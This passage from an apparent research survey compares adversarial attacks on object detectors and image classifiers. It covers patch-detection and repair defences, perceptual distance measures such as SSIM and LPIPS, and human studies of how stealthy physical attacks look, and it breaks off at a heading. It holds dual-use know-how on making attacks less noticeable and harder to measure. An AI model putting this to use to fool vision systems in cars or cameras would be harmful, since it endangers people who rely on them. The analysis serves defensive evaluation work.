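ADA depends on the classifier as well as the attack. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, on 500 images altered by that attack and the 500 originals, so ADA measures how easily a defender could recognise an attack after seeing hundreds of examples of it. LDAP remained the hardest attack to spot when they varied the number of training images.

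Patches are harder to detect when the defender has not seen them before. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to spot ten patches that other researchers had designed to fool programs that label whole images. On COCO photographs, the best classifier reached an average accuracy of 99.3% when the training and test images contained the same patch. When Kumar and Agarwal trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average was 79.9%.

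The combination that did best on familiar patches lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where a different combination did best. Even that combination's accuracy ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which patch it had trained on. An ADA difference of 2 points between two attacks is small compared with this 13-point range.

ADA also combines two kinds of error. A value of 75% could mean that the program catches every attacked image but wrongly flags half of the clean ones, or catches half of the attacked images and flags no clean ones. An attack is far more likely to get past the second program. Attacked images are much rarer in practice than in a test where they make up half. If a program is wrong on 10% of images of either kind, and 10 images in 10,000 contain a patch, it will catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

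### Finding the patch is not the same as repairing the damage

Zhu and colleagues' classifier can only reject an image, which is of limited use in a car that still has to detect objects on the road. Other defences locate the patch, cover it with a plain colour or a reconstruction of the scene, and run the detector on the repaired image. Researchers have often judged these defences by how accurately they locate the patch.

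Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested this practice in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 benchmark of 11 defences with 94 patches and 94,000 images. They measured the IoU between each defence's mask and the true patch, then the detector's AP for people on the repaired images. The table gives results for three defences against three attacks. T-SEA's patch is a conventional square, TC-EGA's is a repeating texture for clothing, and DM-NAP's is a computer-generated picture of a Pomeranian dog.

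| Attack | AP without defence | NAPGuard: IoU, AP | PAD: IoU, AP | NutNet: IoU, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 0.77, 79.2 | 0.24, 73.6 | 0.18, 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 0.49, 68.2 | 0.21, 72.8 | 0.44, 80.2 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 0.35, 74.0 | 0.19, 84.6 | 0.13, 81.3 |

NAPGuard locates all three patches most accurately, but it restores detection best only against T-SEA and ranks last of the three defenses against the other two attacks. Across all the attacks that hide people, NutNet has the highest average AP, slightly ahead of NAPGuard (76.5 compared with 75.9). NutNet's worst result is clearly better than NAPGuard's (55.8 compared with 46.9).

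IoU penalises a mask for covering background, even though covering background may not harm the detector. Suppose a patch has 3,600 pixels. A mask that covers half of the patch and no background has an IoU of 0.5 and leaves 1,800 adversarial pixels in the image. A mask that covers the whole patch and 7,200 pixels of background has an IoU of 0.33, but it removes the attack completely.

A defence that covers more than the patch does harm when the extra pixels belong to a person. In tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them. On images without any patch, NutNet lowered the average AP from 92.7 to 89.4, while NAPGuard left it almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object, but a fair comparison also needs the AP on clean images.

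These results also depend on the training images. With SAC, the defence from *Segment and Complete*, AP was only 4.2 against a patch from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. It rose to 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their more varied collection, which did not include that patch. More training data did not always help. When they retrained NAPGuard on the photographs from *APRICOT*, its AP against the same patch fell from 52.2 to 43.9.

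## Perceptual distance as the cost of whole-image perturbations

Attacks that change a whole image alter nearly every pixel, so the area altered is not useful for comparing them. Researchers instead measure how much the altered image differs from the original. Winter and colleagues built a benchmark for this in February 2026. Their results show that L∞, the usual limit on such attacks, can be a poor guide to how much an image changes.

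### Four attacks, seven detectors

The benchmark covers four attacks:

- OSFD (2024) weakens the image features that matter most to the detector and strengthens the ones around them, to cause errors of any kind.
- EBAD (2023) makes the detector mislabel objects. It combines perturbations made on several detectors and refines them by querying one of these.
- CAA (2022) also causes mislabelling, and exploits the detector's expectations about which objects appear together.
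- PhantomSponges (2023) adds the same perturbation to every image, to make the detector report many objects that do not exist.

Winter and colleagues chose recent attacks with public code for their benchmark. No recent vanishing attack on whole images had public code, so the benchmark lacks the type of attack that most patch studies test.

All seven detectors were trained on COCO, and the test images came from VOC. The attacks had white-box access to YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. The other four detectors (FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO) were only black-box targets.

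### Separating location from labelling

A fall in mAP does not show whether the detector lost an object or gave it the wrong name. Winter and colleagues therefore add two metrics, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5. APloc is AP with all classes merged into one, so a correctly placed box counts whatever its label. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector finds and labels correctly:

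CSR = objects found and correctly labelled / all true objects

The next table applies both to the invented test set of four people.

| Change to the output | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100% |
| Person B gets the label "dog" | 90 | 75% |
| Person B vanishes | 62.5 | 75% |
| A false box F appears | 83.3 | 100% |

CSR falls by the same amount whether the detector misses person B or labels person B a dog, and only APloc distinguishes the two cases. The formula for CSR therefore does not support Winter and colleagues' description of it as independent of failures to locate objects.

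On YOLOv3, EBAD at ε = 30 lowers CSR by 51.0% but APloc by only 19.5%, as expected of a mislabelling attack. OSFD lowers APloc by 93.5% and CSR by 70.2%. Under OSFD, YOLOv3 still finds and correctly labels 25.6% of the objects, although its mAP is only 6.6. Many of those correct boxes must rank below false ones. As with partial boxes on pedestrians, mAP alone makes the detector seem to miss more objects than it does.

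### How SSIM and LPIPS compare two images

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) × (2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

- μ is the mean brightness of a window.
- σ² is its variance, a measure of contrast.
- σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern.
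- C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for brightness from 0 to 255, that keep the ratio stable in flat areas.

The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Unlike the Lp norms, SSIM depends on where the change is. Suppose an attacker adds random noise with a variance of 25, or about 5 levels per pixel, without changing the mean. SSIM falls to 0.73 in a window of clear sky with a variance of 4, but only to 0.99 in a window of foliage with a variance of 1,600.

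LPIPS compares the two images inside a neural network that has learned to recognise objects. Winter and colleagues use AlexNet, an early network of this kind. At every position in several of its layers, the network produces a list of feature values. The calculation scales each list to a length of 1, takes the difference between the two images, and multiplies each feature's difference by a learned weight:

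LPIPS = sum over layers of [average over positions of ‖w × (a − b)‖²]

Here a and b are the scaled lists for the two images, and w holds the weights for that layer. If two features are 3 and 4 in the original and 4 and 3 in the altered image, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared difference before weighting is 0.08. If both features had doubled instead, the difference would be zero.

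The weights in LPIPS come from people's judgements about which of two distorted images looks more like an original. Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS because it matched such judgements better than older measures did in the 2018 paper that introduced it. Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, but no other value has a fixed meaning.

### The lowest L∞ with a larger distance

The table gives the average distances in the benchmark, in order of LPIPS.

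| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD made on Faster R-CNN, ε = 5 | 7 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD made on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges, ε = 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
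| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

OSFD has the lowest L∞, yet its LPIPS is nearly twice that of EBAD at ε = 10. For the version of OSFD made on YOLOv3, Winter and colleagues give an LPIPS of 0.19 in their text and 0.20 in their table. After looking at the images, they reject the conclusion, based on L∞ alone, that OSFD is the least visible attack.

The table also shows that the same ε can correspond to different perturbation sizes, because the attacks use ε differently. EBAD's L∞ equals its ε exactly, but CAA limits only each step, and its average L∞ reaches 43.5 at ε = 10. Tripling ε raises CAA's L∞ by only 29%. In PhantomSponges, ε affects the L2 norm, evidently in other units, since the measured L2 is 9,746. At ε = 30, CAA has a higher L∞ than EBAD but a lower L2 and LPIPS.

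L2 follows LPIPS much more closely than L∞ does. It ranks the eight versions in the same order as LPIPS, except that PhantomSponges and the stronger CAA swap places. Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 may be a better limit for attackers to use. SSIM ranks the eight versions exactly as LPIPS does.

The comparison between OSFD and EBAD has a weakness, though. OSFD resizes each image, and Winter and colleagues measured its L∞ at the new size but the other three distances after returning the image to its original size. A typical VOC photograph has 500 by 375 pixels with three colour values each, or 562,500 values. If none of these changed by more than 7, L2 could not exceed 7 × √562,500 = 5,250, but the measured L2 averages are 7,708 and 8,256.

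Resizing must therefore have changed some values by more than 7 levels, and part of OSFD's LPIPS may come from lost detail rather than from the attack. The spread of its L2 fits this explanation, because photographs differ a lot in how much fine detail they can lose. The standard deviation is 37% of the mean for OSFD made on YOLOv3, compared with 9% for EBAD at ε = 10. Measuring the LPIPS of clean photographs resized in the same way would show whether resizing contributes.

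### Damage at a given distance

The next table lists the LPIPS and relative drop in mAP for each attack. All the attacks had access to YOLOv3 except the OSFD version made on Faster R-CNN, and none had access to YOLOX or DINO.

| Attack | LPIPS | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 0.11 | 71.0% | – | – |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 0.13 | 83.8% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | 0.17 | 70.4% | 70.2% | 15.4% |
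| OSFD made on YOLOv3 | 0.20 | 91.3% | 84.3% | 27.3% |
| PhantomSponges | 0.23 | 16.0% | 19.1% | 2.3% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 0.31 | 92.1% | 10.6% | 3.8% |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 0.40 | 74.5% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 0.62 | 76.1% | – | – |

On YOLOv3, much of the distortion in the stronger versions lowers accuracy very little. Raising EBAD's ε from 10 to 50 multiplies its LPIPS by more than five but adds only 5 percentage points to the drop in mAP. CAA at ε = 10 lowers mAP more than any version of EBAD does, and its LPIPS is lower than that of every EBAD version except the weakest. PhantomSponges appears inefficient because it aims to add false boxes while leaving the real ones in place, and mAP does not measure the delay this causes.

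The attacks rank completely differently on unfamiliar detectors. CAA at ε = 10 is among the most damaging attacks on YOLOv3 per unit of LPIPS, but it hardly affects YOLOX, whereas OSFD lowers YOLOX's mAP by 84%. Damage per unit of LPIPS must therefore be reported together with the detector and the attacker's access to it. The attacks also require computing time, which is 44 seconds per image for OSFD, 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

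DINO is the most robust detector. OSFD generated on YOLOv3 lowers its mAP from 89.6 to about 65, and the other three attacks lower it by less than 5%. Even under OSFD, DINO's CSR falls only from 96.9% to about 85%, so it still finds and correctly names most objects. A version of OSFD generated on Mask R-CNN does more damage, with a drop of 40.2%, but the benchmark's table of distances omits it, so the most effective attack on DINO has no published LPIPS.

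Winter and colleagues attribute DINO's resistance to its transformer architecture, which differs from the convolutional networks on which most attackers make their perturbations. That can be only part of the reason, because DETR and their version of Mask R-CNN also contain transformers, and OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3 lower DETR's mAP by 89.5% and Mask R-CNN's by 85.5%. DINO also has the highest clean mAP of the seven detectors and a larger feature-extracting network than either of these two. That network belongs to the same family as Mask R-CNN's, which could explain why perturbations made on Mask R-CNN transfer better to DINO.

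The same distortion can also lose much of its effect when the detector changes only slightly. After Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on unattacked VOC photographs, its mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 rose from 22.0 to 48.7, while its clean mAP stayed at 75.8. They attribute the recovery to the closer match between training and test images. The perturbations may also have worked less well because they were fitted to the old weights. The same training raised mAP under OSFD only from 6.6 to 8.3.

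### When the image returns to its original size

The main benchmark excludes AFOG, a 2025 attack on transformer-based detectors, because its effect depends so strongly on image size. With an L∞ of 30, AFOG lowered DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.2 on images at the size it uses internally. When Winter and colleagues returned the attacked images to their original size, mAP rose to 66.6, reducing the relative drop from 84% to 17%.

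The four-pixel example from the discussion of norms shows how. One attacker changed the pixels by +20, −20, +20 and −20. If a program halves the image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, each pair cancels and the perturbation disappears. A change of +20, +20, −20 and −20 has the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms, but leaves +20 and −20 after averaging.

An attacker who can alter the image after the software has resized it could get AFOG's full effect, but one who can alter only the original file would get the much smaller effect.

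Making a perturbation withstand resizing can also make it more visible. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) compares methods that alter photographs to stop face-recognition systems from learning from them. One method, UE, produces fine grain that resizing weakens, while the paper's own method, LPID, uses broader patterns designed to withstand resizing. At the same ε of 8/255, the two have almost the same SSIM (0.912 for UE and 0.917 for LPID), but LPID has a higher LPIPS (0.161, compared with 0.104 for UE).

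*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) reports similar perceptual distances for perturbations that keep AI tools from editing a photograph. At an ε of 4/255, average SSIM stays between 0.953 and 0.966 across nine methods, while LPIPS ranges from 0.067 to 0.207. The paper's final method, designed to work at many image sizes, has the highest LPIPS.

Part of that disagreement may arise because the paper calculates SSIM at full size but LPIPS after shrinking both images to one megapixel. Shrinking an image weakens fine noise but preserves broad patterns, so an LPIPS value is hard to interpret without knowing the image size used.

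### At what LPIPS does a change become visible?

Winter and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly visible and those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. They based this on their own inspection of the images, and acknowledge that finding a real threshold would take a separate study.

They call OSFD's low L∞ misleading because the images look worse than that value suggests, yet under the rule, an LPIPS of 0.17 to 0.20 would make the attack hardly visible.

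Averages also hide large differences between images. EBAD at ε = 10 has a mean distance of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and CAA at ε = 30 has a mean of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about a tenth of EBAD's images exceed 0.2, and about a fifth of CAA's fall below 0.2. Winter and colleagues recommend judging visibility image by image.

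An LPIPS distance is easier to judge when compared with that of a harmless edit. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked programs that answer questions about images, with an ε of 8/255. They compared the perturbation with two everyday edits, again using AlexNet for LPIPS.

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
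| Saving again as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

By this standard, EBAD at ε = 10 is about 1.5 times as far from the original as a tiny crop, and OSFD made on YOLOv3 is nearly three times as far, although the studies used different photographs.

The crop also shows a flaw in both measures. Hardly anyone would notice the crop, but it scores worse than the attack on both, and its SSIM is lower than that of PhantomSponges. Small shifts move the edges in an image, and SSIM in particular drops when edges don't line up. A visible attack that keeps every edge in place could therefore score better than an invisible one that resizes the image.

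An attack with a low mean LPIPS can still visibly alter some images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that a minority of their attacked images look altered on close inspection. Across their 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean LPIPS never exceeds 0.080, but the highest value for a single image ranges from 0.226 to 0.385.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) take the stricter view that a lower LPIPS shows only lower measured distortion, not that people cannot see the change. Because two versions of an attack may succeed on different images, which can make a comparison of their averages misleading, they repeat the comparison on images where both succeed.

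LPIPS would become an even weaker guide to visibility if attackers optimised for it. It is differentiable, so an optimiser can compute how each pixel affects the score. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, use this to raise an LPIPS distance that programs for spotting AI-generated images rely on. Someone attacking an object detector could instead lower LPIPS while keeping changes that people notice.

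### Several indices and no single order

Reporting several indices guards against the flaws of any one, but the indices may disagree. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used nine indices to measure seven attacks on image classifiers, all run at an ε of 16/255. LPIPS ranged from 0.155 to 0.343.

The table ranks three of the attacks, with 1 for the least distortion. MS-SSIM is SSIM calculated at several image sizes. NIQE measures how natural the altered image looks, without using the original, and FID compares the altered images as a group with the originals.

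| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | MS-SSIM | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| MDCSMI | 47% | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| OPS | 96% | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

OPS is the best of the seven by NIQE and the worst by MS-SSIM and FID. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025), which tests ways of removing hidden watermarks from images, likewise finds that SSIM, LPIPS and a third index do not rank methods consistently. It rescales all three from 0 to 1 and merges them into one score. This gives a single ranking but hides the disagreement. If the scaling uses the best and worst results in the test, adding one extreme manipulation also changes every other score.

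Dai and colleagues also object to comparing attacks at the same ε. At the same ε, PGD looks the cleanest of the seven attacks, but it succeeds only a third as often as OPS. Dai and colleagues therefore vary ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and compare attacks at equal success rates. To match PGD's success rate, the stronger attacks need only a much smaller ε, and they distort the image less than PGD does. In a second experiment, five attacks with a success rate of about 63% had LPIPS values from 0.042 to 0.320.

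It would also be fairer to compare OSFD with EBAD at equal success. At ε = 10, EBAD lowers YOLOv3's mAP by 71%, while OSFD at its default setting lowers it by 91%. With a weaker setting, OSFD lowers it by 73%. Winter and colleagues report the mAP loss at that setting but not the LPIPS, so OSFD may be no more visible than EBAD for the same damage.

### Why patches do not fit the scale

Winter and colleagues exclude patches because most are visible by design and their cost depends on other things, such as size, shape and how well they suit the scene. They also exclude physical attacks, since nobody can standardise printing, lighting and camera angle in a digital test. They call for a separate benchmark for patches. (Their survey does list a few patch attacks that are meant to be hard to see, including RPAttack, and these might fit the existing scale.)

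Researchers can calculate LPIPS for a patch, but the result can mislead. In the comparison by Zhu, Su and colleagues, the patches on Faster R-CNN had LPIPS values between 0.012 and 0.101, all below the 0.11 of EBAD at ε = 10. All of these patches would be hardly visible under the rule of thumb, including the DPatch that grew to 97% of the person's area.

LPIPS averages local distances over all positions in the image, so a conspicuous patch can score lower than a faint perturbation of the whole image. If a patch covers 5% of the image and produces a local distance of 0.6 there and zero elsewhere, its LPIPS is 0.03. A faint perturbation with a distance of 0.11 everywhere scores nearly four times as high, although a viewer would spot the patch first.

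The Lp norms do not provide a common scale either, as the earlier example of a 60 by 60 patch showed. Reporting both the average LPIPS and the highest LPIPS in any small window would at least reveal a patch that barely changes the average. But only tests with people can establish how much faint distortion across an image is as noticeable as one bright square.

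## Human ratings of how natural an attack looks

LPIPS and SSIM compare an altered image with its original, but someone walking past an adversarial poster has no original to compare it with, so researchers also ask people what they see. These studies use "stealth" for four different things, and an attack can have one kind of stealth without the others.

### Four meanings of stealth

If a man wears an adversarial T-shirt with a cartoon dog on it, the change is obvious next to a photograph of him in a plain shirt. The shirt may still look natural on a street and arouse no suspicion, although some passers-by will notice it. By contrast, hardly anyone examines a small sticker with a strange pattern on a lamp post, but it looks unnatural to those who do.

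| Meaning of stealth | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| No visible difference from the original | Side-by-side comparison of the clean and attacked images |
| Looks natural in the scene | Rating study |
| Arouses no suspicion | Rating study that asks about suspicion |
| Goes unnoticed by a passer-by | Timed spotting task |

The side-by-side comparison is the strictest test. If people cannot tell the attacked image from the original, the attack also passes the other three tests, as long as the original looks ordinary. A physical attack that fails the comparison may still look natural to passers-by, because they never see the clean version.

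A rating study directs people's attention to the object, so it cannot show whether they would have noticed it unprompted. A timed spotting task can test this if viewers do not know about the attack beforehand. They see a scene for a few seconds and then report what was in it. If the researcher tells them to look for a patch, the task instead measures how hard the patch is to find, which is closer to a security guard's situation than to a passer-by's.

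### The PAN study

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, collected ratings for 2,688 driving-simulator images of vehicles. Their collection, Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN), includes seven versions of a vehicle: one clean, one with ordinary decorative paint, and five with published attacks (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, DAS and UPC, the camouflage attack of Huang and colleagues). Each version appears in 384 views, which combine two backgrounds, two light levels, three distances, eight pitch angles and four yaw angles. The attack patterns target seven image classifiers and three object detectors.

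The raters were 126 people from a university campus, with an average age of 22. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, for an average of 15 ratings per image. After quality control, every image still had at least 10.

The main text describes the question only as evaluating an image's "naturalness". In interviews afterwards, three participants said they had developed their own vague criterion for each rating level. The scores therefore measure the second meaning of stealth, as each rater understood it.

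The clean vehicle received an average rating of 3.93, and MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, received 2.77. The clean images scored more than a point below the maximum, perhaps because simulated scenes never look quite real. The gap of 1.16 points is therefore more informative than MeshAdv's rating alone.

### What raised and lowered the ratings

Viewing conditions had the largest effect on naturalness, raising it by up to 34.73%. For an attack rated 2.5, that would be 0.87 points, or three-quarters of the gap between MeshAdv and the clean vehicle. Images looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light, at a pitch of 0° and at a yaw of 90°, while the background made no significant difference.

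The picture on the vehicle mattered less. UPC, AdvCam and DAS model their patterns on a natural image, here a bird, the cartoon character Pikachu and a smile, respectively. Replacing these with a cat raised their ratings by 8.1%, 6.0% and 5.0%. The target model had no significant effect.

Changing the viewing distance or angle can also reverse a ranking. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at a distance of 10 metres and at yaw angles of 135° and 180°. A study that shows both attacks from the same single view could therefore favour either one, depending on the view. Li and colleagues recommend reporting ratings under several conditions.

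People also gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or fell more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make patterns look more natural by steering people's gaze elsewhere, but the correlation does not establish this. Distance alone could produce part of it, because a more distant vehicle gets higher ratings and also fills less of the image, so less of the gaze falls on it. DAS, which is meant to evade human attention, did not produce a distinctive gaze pattern.

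### A program that predicts the ratings

Li and colleagues also trained a neural network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to estimate the rating from a single image, without the clean version. For each rating level, DPA learns a typical set of image features. It compares a new image with all five sets, converts the similarities into probabilities p₁ to p₅, and calculates:

predicted rating = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

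If the network assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 2, 0.5 to 3 and 0.3 to 4, its predicted rating is the weighted average, 3.1. Training brings these probabilities closer to the distribution of the human ratings. It also penalises the network for relying on parts of the image where people did not look.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. PSNR is an older measure based on squared pixel differences, and HyperIQA is an existing network for judging image quality, here retrained on PAN. The second column gives results for 504 real photographs, which people rated in the same way. None of the networks had trained on these photographs.

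| Measure | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| HyperIQA, retrained | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |

Most of DPA's lead over SSIM comes from training on human ratings of attacks, not from its special design. HyperIQA's score rose from 0.16 to 0.73 after retraining. SSIM and LPIPS understandably did poorly, because an ordinary paint job can differ greatly from the clean vehicle and still look natural.

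DPA is not accurate enough to settle close comparisons on real photographs. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.43 means that DPA's scores match the raters' judgement of which of two images looks more natural in about 65% of cases, compared with 78% at a correlation of 0.75 and 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues average their results over the versions of the vehicle. If they calculated a separate correlation for each version, the figures measure how well DPA ranks different views of one attack, not how well it ranks different attacks.

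### Stealth without participants

Li and colleagues surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that describe their attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 contain no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it with people, each in a different way. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, calls for standard benchmarks and evaluation criteria.

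A typical example is Hu and Shi's *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022), in which they shine a triangle of light onto a street sign to imitate a natural reflection. Image classifiers mislabelled the sign in 83.5% of 103 outdoor tests. To support their claim that the attack is stealthy, Hu and Shi compare their photographs with those of a sticker, a laser and a shadow attack, and judge their own to be the least conspicuous. They write that people have difficulty telling the light from a natural reflection, but they did not test this with participants.

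Hu and Shi's argument also mixes three meanings of stealth: the light looks natural, the attacker can switch it on only when needed, and the reflector stands far enough from the sign to avoid suspicion. Each point is plausible but needs its own test. To test the first, Hu and Shi could have mixed photographs of real reflections with photographs of the attack and asked people which ones were staged. If people did no better than chance, the claim that the light looks natural would hold.

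Without such data, nobody can weigh the attack's effect against its visibility. In digital tests with triangles, the success rate rises from 22.6% at the lowest light intensity to 96.8% at the highest. The brighter triangles are presumably easier to notice, but the paper does not measure how much easier.

### What recent user studies asked

Four user studies from 2025 and 2026 each measured something different. Two concern object detectors, but neither uses a conventional patch.

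*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, a fabrication attack like the earlier NDD and SIB. It generates images that detectors report as a stop sign but that people should not take for one. Across eight detectors, it succeeded in an average of 82.7% of simulated cases. The researchers asked 121 people whether each image contained a real stop sign and whether it was "likely to appear in daily life". They worded the second question this way to avoid hinting at anything malicious.

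| Image | Contains a real stop sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 90% | – |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| NDD without the word | 26% | 18% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |

Participants rated DiffSign as more natural than the two other attacks they recognised as fake, but most still did not expect to see it in daily life. NDD with the word "STOP" scored highest for naturalness, presumably because most people took it for a real stop sign. This type of attack fails if people take it for a real sign, so the naturalness score is meaningful only together with the answers to the first question.

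*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that digitally repaints whole vehicles to match either their immediate surroundings or a typical feature of the scene. Participants saw the results of three methods and chose the one that best matched the surroundings or the feature. They chose this method 53.1% of the time for surroundings and 85.3% of the time for scene features.

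Fang and colleagues treat these preferences as evidence of stealth, but the preferences measure how well a vehicle matches a reference, not how natural it looks. For cars in a parking lot, the reference is a tree, and a car that matched it perfectly could still look out of place among the other cars. In a second study, they asked which vehicle looked most natural in its scene, but compared their full method only with weaker versions of itself. The full method received 71.4% of the choices on aerial photographs and 94.6% on COCO. A choice among three also shows only which looks most natural, and all three could look odd.

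The study closest to a test with passers-by is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which uses a pattern printed on an umbrella to lure camera drones towards the person they are following. Its target is a tracker, which follows one object from frame to frame, not a detector. Two hundred people watched a video of a crowd in which one person holds an umbrella on a day without rain. When asked whether they had noticed this person, 58% said no, 32.5% had noticed but paid little attention, and 9.5% had paid special attention.

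These figures measure how noticeable it is to carry an umbrella, not how noticeable the pattern is. To test the pattern, Xie and colleagues showed participants their umbrella beside eight from shops. It tied for third most eye-catching, but only 10 of the 200 participants chose it as the most suspicious. The two meanings of stealth therefore gave different results. Xie and colleagues infer that the other 95% did not find it suspicious, but some of them could have found it suspicious and still chosen another umbrella as the most suspicious.

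*IAP* (2025) tested the strictest meaning of natural, whether people can tell an attacked image from a clean one, though its patches target image classifiers and face recognition. The patch covers 14% of the image but changes it mainly where the eye is least sensitive. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared clean and attacked images side by side. They identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a rival method, MPGD. On one of the classifiers, the average LPIPS distance within the patch area was 0.12 for IAP and 0.24 for MPGD. People therefore detected MPGD more than 20 times as often although its LPIPS distance was only twice as large, a gap that could not have been predicted from LPIPS alone.

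### The case for and against asking people

A human study directly measures how natural an attack looks to people, while an automatic index only estimates it, so researchers must first check the index against human ratings. The weak correlations between indices and human ratings on PAN show how poorly an index can perform when it is moved from digital noise to painted vehicles.

The most obvious drawback of human ratings is their cost. Participants in PAN received $15 each, or $1,890 in total, for up to 73 hours of combined time. Many research groups could afford that once, but not for every size and opacity of a patch. Human ratings are also too slow for an optimiser that needs a stealth score at each of thousands of steps.

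The wording and instructions can also change the result. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people a clean image and a strongly perturbed one, then asked them which of 50 further images were perturbed. People who have seen these examples know what to look for, so they will probably detect more than an unsuspecting viewer would. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a survey of 127 people, included unaltered images so that the questions would not imply that every image was edited. Unaltered images also reveal false alarms. An attack seems fairly visible if people call 35% of attacked images altered but few clean ones, but not if they also call 30% of the clean ones altered.

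Inattentive participants add noise to the ratings. *SCOOTER* (2025), a proposed standard procedure for rating attacked images, includes six attention checks among 106 images and excludes anyone who fails two or more.

If each participant gives one answer, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points with 28 people and 9 points with 121. These samples are large enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between IAP and MPGD, but too small to detect most differences between similar attacks. Adding participants does not help if they are shown only one design, such as a single adversarial umbrella. Students and machine-learning specialists may also notice different things than drivers or guards would.

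Ratings from different studies are hard to compare. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which disguises attacks on traffic signs as natural damage, had 32 people rate signs on five levels, from "highly unrealistic" to "highly realistic". Each group of images included a real sign for comparison. PAN also uses five levels, but its participants rated one simulated image at a time, so a 3 in one study may not mean the same as a 3 in the other.

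Ratings from different studies would be easier to compare if every study included a clean object and reported the gap between its rating and the attack's. For example, if one attack scores 3.0 where the clean object scores 3.9, and another scores 3.4 where the clean object scores 4.8, the second has the higher rating but the larger gap (1.4 points compared with 0.9). The gap still depends on the scale and the scenes, so a reliable ranking requires the same people to rate both attacks under the same conditions.

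## Physical trials and scores for practicality

Trials of printed patches are as hard to compare as human ratings, because each research group tests a few objects with its own printer, camera, distance and light. A higher success rate may only reflect easier conditions. Digital tests can apply the same rules to thousands of images, but they often leave out the conditions that weaken a printed patch. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of both kinds of test by rendering digital patches realistically onto photographs of real road signs.

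### Patches on 14,651 road signs

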